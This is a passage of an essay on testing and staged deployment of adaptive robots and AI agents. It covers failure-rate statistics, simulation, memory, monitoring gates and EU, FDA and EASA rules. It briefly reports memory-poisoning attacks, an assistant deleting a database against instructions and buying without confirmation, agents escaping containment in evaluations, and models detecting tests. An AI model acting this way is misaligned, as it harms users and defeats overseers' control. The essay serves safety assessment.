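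Uesato and colleagues assume that weaker versions of an agent fail in ways related to how the final version fails. That assumption is less safe for an agent that adapts, because an early version may fail by learning nothing during a session, while the finished agent fails by learning the wrong thing, as the agent that followed a bad partner did. Their method also searches only within the training distribution, so it wouldn't generate the sliding door case.

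He, Tian and colleagues (2026) apply similar ideas to physical robots in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*. In simulation, their four-legged robot failed about once in 2,800 runs. Collecting 100 failures at random would have taken about 280,000 runs, so they estimated the failure rate from about 120,000 weighted runs. They also ran 50 weighted trials of a real arm putting a banana on a plate, and estimated the original policy's failure rate at 11.2%, with a 95% interval from 6.2% to 16.7%. The weighting apparently helped, since 50 ordinary trials with that failure rate would give an interval about 17 points wide instead of 10.5.

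The interval doesn't account for errors in the model that predicted which situations were risky. In the team's improved system, that model also decided when a specialist policy should take over, so if it missed a risky situation, the robot could fail there and the test could miss the failure. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) combines importance sampling with exploration that adapts as results come in, which should help find dangerous regions that the initial prediction missed.

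*Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) chooses each trial by how much it is expected to reveal about a robot's performance across factors such as object positions and camera angles. In 2,331 real trials on three tasks, this typically needed at least 20–40% fewer trials than random testing. The tester still has to list the factors, so the method can't find a hazard that nobody listed.

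### Stopping early and scoring partial progress

Showing which of two agents is better on average takes fewer trials than ruling out rare failures, but still more than many papers use. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, cites an example in which two policies have 20 trials each and differ by 18 percentage points. The chance that the apparently worse policy is actually better is more than one in ten.

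Snyder and colleagues let the tester stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The evidence $X$ starts at 1. After each pair of trials, in which the old agent scores $r_0$ and the new one $r_1$ on a scale from 0 to 1, it becomes

$$X_{\text{new}}=X_{\text{old}}\,\big[1+\xi\,(r_1-r_0)\big]$$

where $\xi$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly each result counts. The tester declares the new agent better once $X$ reaches 20, which keeps the risk of a false claim below 5%. With $\xi=0.5$ and a steady lead of 0.5, each pair multiplies the evidence by 1.25, and 14 pairs are enough.

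Scoring partial progress also helps, because it distinguishes a robot that completes most of a job before failing from one that never moves. On data from five real tasks, with 500 trials planned, the method that used partial scores needed 286 trials and reached a conclusion on four tasks. The best method that scored only success or failure needed 376 trials and reached a conclusion on two.

These savings don't apply to rare disasters. A session with no gas leak counts as only one clean session, however well the robot performed, so the $3/n$ limit still applies. The method also requires independent trials, so for an adapting agent each pair should be two complete sessions on a new task, not two episodes from the middle of a session.

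### Combining simulated and real tests

Simulated tests are cheap, but the simulator may be wrong. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct for this by running some tests both ways:

$$\text{estimate}=\text{average simulated score}+\text{average of (real − simulated) over the pairs}$$

If a robot succeeds in 90% of 2,000 simulated kitchens, and its success rate is 5 points lower in reality than in simulation across 60 kitchens tested both ways, its estimated real-world success rate is 85%. The large number of simulations makes the 90% figure precise, but the 5-point gap is only as precise as 60 pairs allow, so beyond some point more simulation doesn't improve the estimate.

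The team tested this with a robot arm that picked up objects, mostly toy kitchen items, using 60 paired evaluations at a time.

| Policy and test conditions | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on one task | 0.72 | over 25% |
| π0 (general policy), four starting positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| π0, three starting positions | about −0.05 | none |

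Combining real and simulated scores helps only if the gap between them varies less than the real scores do. When the two vary equally, this requires a correlation above 0.5. Dropping one difficult starting position removed the benefit, so a simulator that helps with one test may not help with a slightly different one. The guarantee also assumes that all the objects come from one distribution, but the extra simulated objects came from a separate library that the team filtered to resemble the real ones.

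The number of real tests still limits what simulation can show about rare failures. Suppose 60 pairs of real and simulated sessions produce no failures. The simulator could still miss real failures in up to about 5% of kitchens, and running a million more simulated sessions wouldn't lower that figure. Simulation can support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000 only with thousands of real tests or separate grounds for trusting the simulator.

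### Running the whole adaptation period

The robot studies above tested policies that stayed fixed during each test. An adapting agent takes longer to test because its fifth episode depends on the first four. If a session has five episodes of two minutes each, 3,000 sessions take 500 hours of robot time, or about three weeks without a break. With the 25 episodes that METTA had in its tests, 3,000 sessions would take 2,500 hours. A tester can run many robots in parallel, but every session must still include the early episodes.

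Butler and Finelli note that a system whose failure rate changes over time needs even more testing, because the tester has to estimate the rate at each point in time. Using the same sessions for every episode number limits the extra testing. If the tester counts any serious failure during a session as a failed test, 3,000 clean sessions cover all five episodes together. If the tester instead makes a separate claim for each episode and wants 95% confidence that all five hold, a simple correction raises the requirement to about 4,600 sessions.

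Adaptation probably also makes simulation less useful. If a cup slips in the real first episode but not in the simulated one, the real robot learns to grip harder, and the two robots behave differently from then on. Small errors in the simulator can therefore grow over a session and weaken the correlation that Badithela and colleagues' method depends on. A tester should measure that correlation for late episodes as well as early ones.

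### When the agent keeps its memory

Test sessions that start with a fresh memory show how a robot behaves in its first customer's kitchen. If the robot keeps what it learned when it moves on, its behaviour in the fifty-first kitchen may depend on the previous fifty and the order in which it visited them. Even ten kitchens can be visited in more than 3.6 million different orders.

A random sample of histories supports the same $3/n$ limit, so a tester doesn't need to try every order. But each test now requires a complete history. If three thousand robots must each work in fifty kitchens first, that takes 150,000 sessions before the final test begins, and the result applies only to histories of that length drawn from the same distribution. Real histories keep growing, and nobody knows their distribution. Other people can also influence them. Pan and colleagues describe attacks that plant false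 entries in an agent's memory, which can steer its later actions.

A shared memory makes the problem worse because one bad entry can affect every robot that learns from it at once. If a thousand such robots each run for a day without failure, that may be little more evidence of reliability than one robot running for a day.

A developer can avoid much of this by restoring the tested memory before each new customer, but the robot then loses whatever it would have learned from the others. As a compromise, the developer can update the memory only at intervals and test each new version before using it. If the target failure rate is 1 in 1,000, each version needs 3,000 new sessions without a failure, unless there is good reason to think that the update left most of the agent's behaviour unchanged.

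## Why assess reliability before deployment rather than during it?

Running thousands of complete sessions can take months, and the tests may still not include a sliding door. A developer might therefore prefer to release an adapting agent and learn from its use. The argument for assessing it first has four premises:

- Some failures are irreversible.
- An adapting agent's later behaviour is not the behaviour that testers inspected.
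- Copies of an agent can share a fault.
- A fast learner can change before a monitor responds.

If these hold, at least part of the assessment has to come before release.

### How strong are the premises?

Some failures are irreversible, as the X-15 crash shows, but how much this matters depends on what the agent can do. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant that deleted a company's working database despite instructions not to, and another that made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A backup can restore a database and a shop can refund a purchase, but nothing can undo a crushed hand or a leak of medical records. Irreversibility therefore matters most for agents that move heavy objects near people or handle confidential data, and very little for one that sorts photos.

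Every adapting agent changes after it is tested, so a test before release becomes less informative if the agent later behaves differently. This change alone is therefore a weak reason to test before deployment. It better supports testing whole adaptation sessions instead of a single snapshot, and repeating the assessment when an agent keeps its memory.

Copies do share faults. Pan and colleagues report that agents built on the same model tend to fail together, and identical robots share their hardware too. Suppose $N$ copies have the same fault, each causes harmful events at a constant average rate of $r$ per hour, and the company needs $s$ hours after the first event to stop them all. The expected number of events is then

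$$1+Nrs$$

If each robot causes a harmful event once every 100 hours on average, and it takes five hours to respond to the first event, a fleet of a thousand robots can be expected to cause 51 events in total, including the first. A fleet of ten can be expected to cause 1.5. A small release therefore avoids most of the later harm, but it can't prevent the first event.

There is less evidence that learners outpace monitors. The X-15's controller destroyed the aircraft within seconds, but it was a much simpler system than a learned agent. Much depends on whether the monitor acts before or after the agent. Pan and colleagues recommend sending every tool call, password request and outgoing message through an independent gate that the agent can't switch off, so that each action has to wait for approval however fast the agent learns. The agent may still do harm through a series of steps that each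 look ordinary, so they also recommend a second monitor that examines whole sequences. They cite studies suggesting that this combination allows rapid rollback, although finding the cause of a fault from the records remains difficult. A robot sends motor commands too quickly for a person to approve each one, so it needs automatic limits instead.

### The case for learning from use

Testers cannot list every change an agent will meet in an open world, but the cases they miss come up when real customers use it. A recital (an explanatory passage) in the European Union's AI Act, available on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes monitoring after release as key to addressing the risks of systems that continue to learn.

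Delaying deployment can also harm people. If forklifts in a chain of warehouses injure ten people a year and robots would injure six, each extra year of testing means four more injuries.

One example of learning from field data is Pan and colleagues' analysis of 479 *disengagements*, occasions when a self-driving car left autonomous mode, from four companies testing on California's public roads between December 2017 and November 2019. Disengagements per mile fell for Cruise and Pony AI and stayed flat for Zoox. Waymo's rate fell by an estimated 2% a month, but its monthly counts varied more than a simple model allows for. With that extra variation included, the trend could have been anything from a 5% monthly fall to a 1% monthly rise.

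This is fair evidence that field data can show whether reliability is improving, provided that companies also record how much their systems are used. But the companies could learn from hundreds of disengagements without causing as many accidents, because a disengagement need not involve a crash. Rabanser and colleagues note that coding assistants also became popular despite imperfect reliability, because a person reviews their work before it takes effect. The case for learning from use is therefore strongest where someone can catch or reverse a failure. Its supporters would release an agent to a few customers, monitor it closely and expand the release as the evidence improves.

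### Why a limited release needs its own threshold

A trial of ten robots is already a deployment for the people working beside them. A smaller release reduces $N$ in the formula above, but a first event can still occur. Before the trial, the developer therefore has to decide which failures would be tolerable and show that worse ones are unlikely enough.

Testing alone often can't show that an agent is safe enough to deploy. Suppose ten robots will work 1,000 hours each in a trial, and the developer wants to expect no more than 0.1 serious injuries. The injury rate then has to be at most one per 100,000 hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 hours of testing without an injury, thirty times as long as the trial itself. To justify starting the trial, the developer must therefore rely mostly on limits that hold whatever the agent learns, such as a speed cap that the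 learned policy can't override. The developer then has to test whether those limits work and whether the agent adapts usefully within them.

Some rules and proposals already set conditions that a system must meet before wider use. Rabanser and colleagues suggest minimum consistency and safety scores before an agent leaves a contained pilot. The AI Act lets companies test *high-risk* systems, a category covering AI in certain regulated products and sensitive uses, in real conditions before release. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, the company needs an approved test plan, and the trial can last up to six months, extendable once by another six. Mishcon's *Article 60*, a law firm's copy of the same provision, also requires that people be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The approval may be a weak check, however, because 30 days of silence from the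 authority counts as approval where national law allows it.

Agents may need to meet a minimum standard even before a laboratory test. Pan and colleagues cite cybersecurity evaluations, run with the usual safeguards reduced or switched off, in which agents got past their containment and affected real systems.

### A warehouse robot and a purchasing agent

A warehouse robot that carries pallets among people and adapts its driving to new floors, loads and layouts can permanently injure someone in a collision in under a second, before a remote monitor could respond. Before release, the developer can verify that the emergency stop works, that a separate sensor keeps the robot away from people whatever the learned policy does, and that practice on a wet floor doesn't make the robot drive unsafely on a dry one. The first customers can start with a lower speed limit, because a robot moving at a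 quarter of its normal speed has a sixteenth of the kinetic energy in a collision.

Field data is the better guide to situations nobody tested, such as a customer who leaves ladders in the aisles. Within the safety limits, the robot can learn route planning from real use, because a poor route only wastes time.

The balance is different for a software agent that orders and pays for office supplies. Mistakes with money are likely. In the simulated airline that Rabanser and colleagues used, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models. But a company can usually recover from such mistakes and can limit the losses in advance. If the bank refuses to let any customer's agent spend more than $200 a day, fifty trial customers can together lose at most $10,000 a day, however quickly the agent changes. A developer that can afford to refund this amount needs much less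 test evidence before starting a trial than the robot's maker does. The limit has to be enforced outside the agent, because an instruction to ask the user first may fail, as it did in the unauthorised purchase.

The same limit gives much less protection after a full release. A fake shop that deceives one copy can probably deceive the others, and 100,000 copies could lose $20 million in a day. The developer therefore needs another limit on the total that all copies can pay a new seller. Spending limits don't protect against a signed contract or a leaked password, so the agent needs a stricter assessment before it can sign contracts or handle passwords.

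### When the agent can recognise a test

A test is also a task, and meta-training teaches an agent to identify its task from small clues. A test hall offers many, such as dummies in place of people, clean floors and a reset every ten minutes. If a robot's training penalised collisions only in simulated halls with painted floor markings, the robot might drive carefully where it detects markings and carelessly elsewhere, without any intention to deceive. Three thousand sessions without a collision in a marked hall would not reveal the problem. General language models can pick up such clues too. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports that the model showed more signs of detecting that it was being evaluated.

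A tester can remove the clues that distinguish a test from real use, one at a time, and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. A tester can also train a classifier to tell recordings of tests from recordings of real use. If the classifier succeeds easily, the agent could probably learn to tell them apart too. Failure doesn't rule out the problem, because a more capable agent might still succeed. The most direct check is to compare the agent's behaviour in the tests with its behaviour in the first weeks of a limited release. This is a good argument for field data, but it assumes that the agent was safe enough to release.

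### How the rules treat systems that keep learning

According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, the EU's AI Act requires a new *conformity assessment*, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, whenever the system is substantially modified, even if it stays with the same user. For systems that continue to learn after release, a change doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, at the first assessment, and included it in the technical documentation. The Commission's *Recital 128* page adds that the first assessment must have covered the change. It describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which seems broad enough to include an agent like RL², whose weights never change.

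It is less clear what a provider can determine in advance in an open world. The maker of a walking robot can specify how its gait may change with friction, but can't describe a way of opening doors that the robot hasn't discovered yet. Almost every new skill would require a new assessment if the provider had to describe each change beforehand, but if a description of the learning method were enough, the approval could cover nearly anything the agent learned. A more workable approach would be to set limits on behaviour and a minimum level of performance, and let the approval last as long as the agent meets both.

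artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* also requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their life. Developers of systems that keep learning must reduce the risk of *feedback loops*, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, an agent that learns from its own past orders might keep buying from the first seller it tried because it has the most data about that seller.

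Most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set their requirements. These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with listed sensitive uses, such as biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The postponement doesn't cover Article 43, but that article has little practical effect until the requirements apply. Most systems already on the market by then, along with later units of the same model, will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. It is unclear whether learning after release could count as a design change.

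The warehouse robot is covered differently, because the regulation moved machinery out of the group of products to which the AI Act's requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect Article 15, among others, but need not reflect Article 43, so the treatment of changes determined in advance will depend on the machinery law. EU countries may allow real-world trials of such robots under a plan agreed with the authorities. The condition about reversible decisions doesn't apply to these trials, which is understandable because a collision can't be reversed, but its absence makes the other safeguards more important. The purchasing agent probably isn't a high-risk system, because ordering office supplies is not one of the listed uses.

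The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before companies can sell them. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a developer describe the planned changes to a device, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. The FDA reviews this plan together with the device, and the developer can then make the listed changes without a new submission for each one.

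This procedure suits an agent whose developer updates it every few months and validates each version first. It is harder to apply to an agent that changes its behaviour within minutes, because nobody can validate each change before it takes effect. The developer would instead have to validate the adaptation procedure as a whole, for example with a memory reset between patients.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still extending its guidance on AI. The draft that EASA (2026) opened for comment until 12 August adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be absent during the operation. A developer can train a system with reinforcement learning and then fix its behaviour before approval, so adding reinforcement learning doesn't mean that EASA accepts learning in flight. EASA's announcement of the draft doesn't mention systems that keep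 learning after approval, so it gives no indication that they would be acceptable. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) called its approach risk-based and "life-cycle oriented", which suggests that it would still be interested in how a system performs after approval.

### A staged assessment

The following scheme is a synthesis of the arguments and rules above, not an official procedure.

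| Part of the assessment | Warehouse robot | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Establish before release | The emergency stop and separation sensor work before and after adaptation. Complete sessions in varied test warehouses meet the target failure rate. | The spending limit withstands attempts to get round it. Complete sessions with honest and dishonest simulated shops meet the target error rate. |
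| Establish in limited release | Ten slowed robots have no more near-misses per hour than the tests predicted. | Fifty customers see no more wrong payments per 1,000 orders than the tests predicted, and staff notice and refund them quickly. |
| Reassess after | any injury or failed stop, too many near-misses, new sensors, heavier loads | any payment above the limit, too many wrong payments, a new model or tool, the power to sign contracts |
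| Changes the approval covers | new routes and braking habits, within the tested speeds, loads and types of floor | new ordering habits, with approved sellers and within the spending limits |

The developer should test the monitor as well as the agent before release. Pan and colleagues recommend deliberately introducing faults to check that the surrounding system detects, contains and recovers from them. Useful results include how many serious actions the monitor misses, how often it raises false alarms and how long it takes to stop the agent. If the agent could cause intolerable harm within that time, the developer needs a stricter automatic limit, because even a small release would not prevent the first such harm.

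During the limited release, the response to a problem should depend on its severity. Pan and colleagues suggest a range of responses, from keeping more detailed records, to pausing the agent or asking a person to confirm an action, to blocking the action or isolating the whole system. Each pause also lets the developer save the agent's memory for investigation before restoring an earlier version.

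The company should set the triggers for reassessment before it sees any field results. One serious injury should be enough, but less serious errors can have a higher threshold. If testing suggested one wrong payment per 1,000 orders, the company should expect an average of 0.5 in the first 500. If that estimate is correct and errors are independent, the chance of two or more is about 9%, and the chance of three or more is about 1.4%. Three would therefore be a reasonable trigger for a single check after 500 orders. If the company checks after every order for months, it needs a stricter rule to keep false alarms rare.

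The approval should cover what an agent learns for one customer separately from what it passes on to others. A robot may adjust its braking to one warehouse's floor without a new assessment, as long as it stays within the tested limits. If the developer combines memory from the whole fleet, the result is a new version that needs new tests and another limited release.
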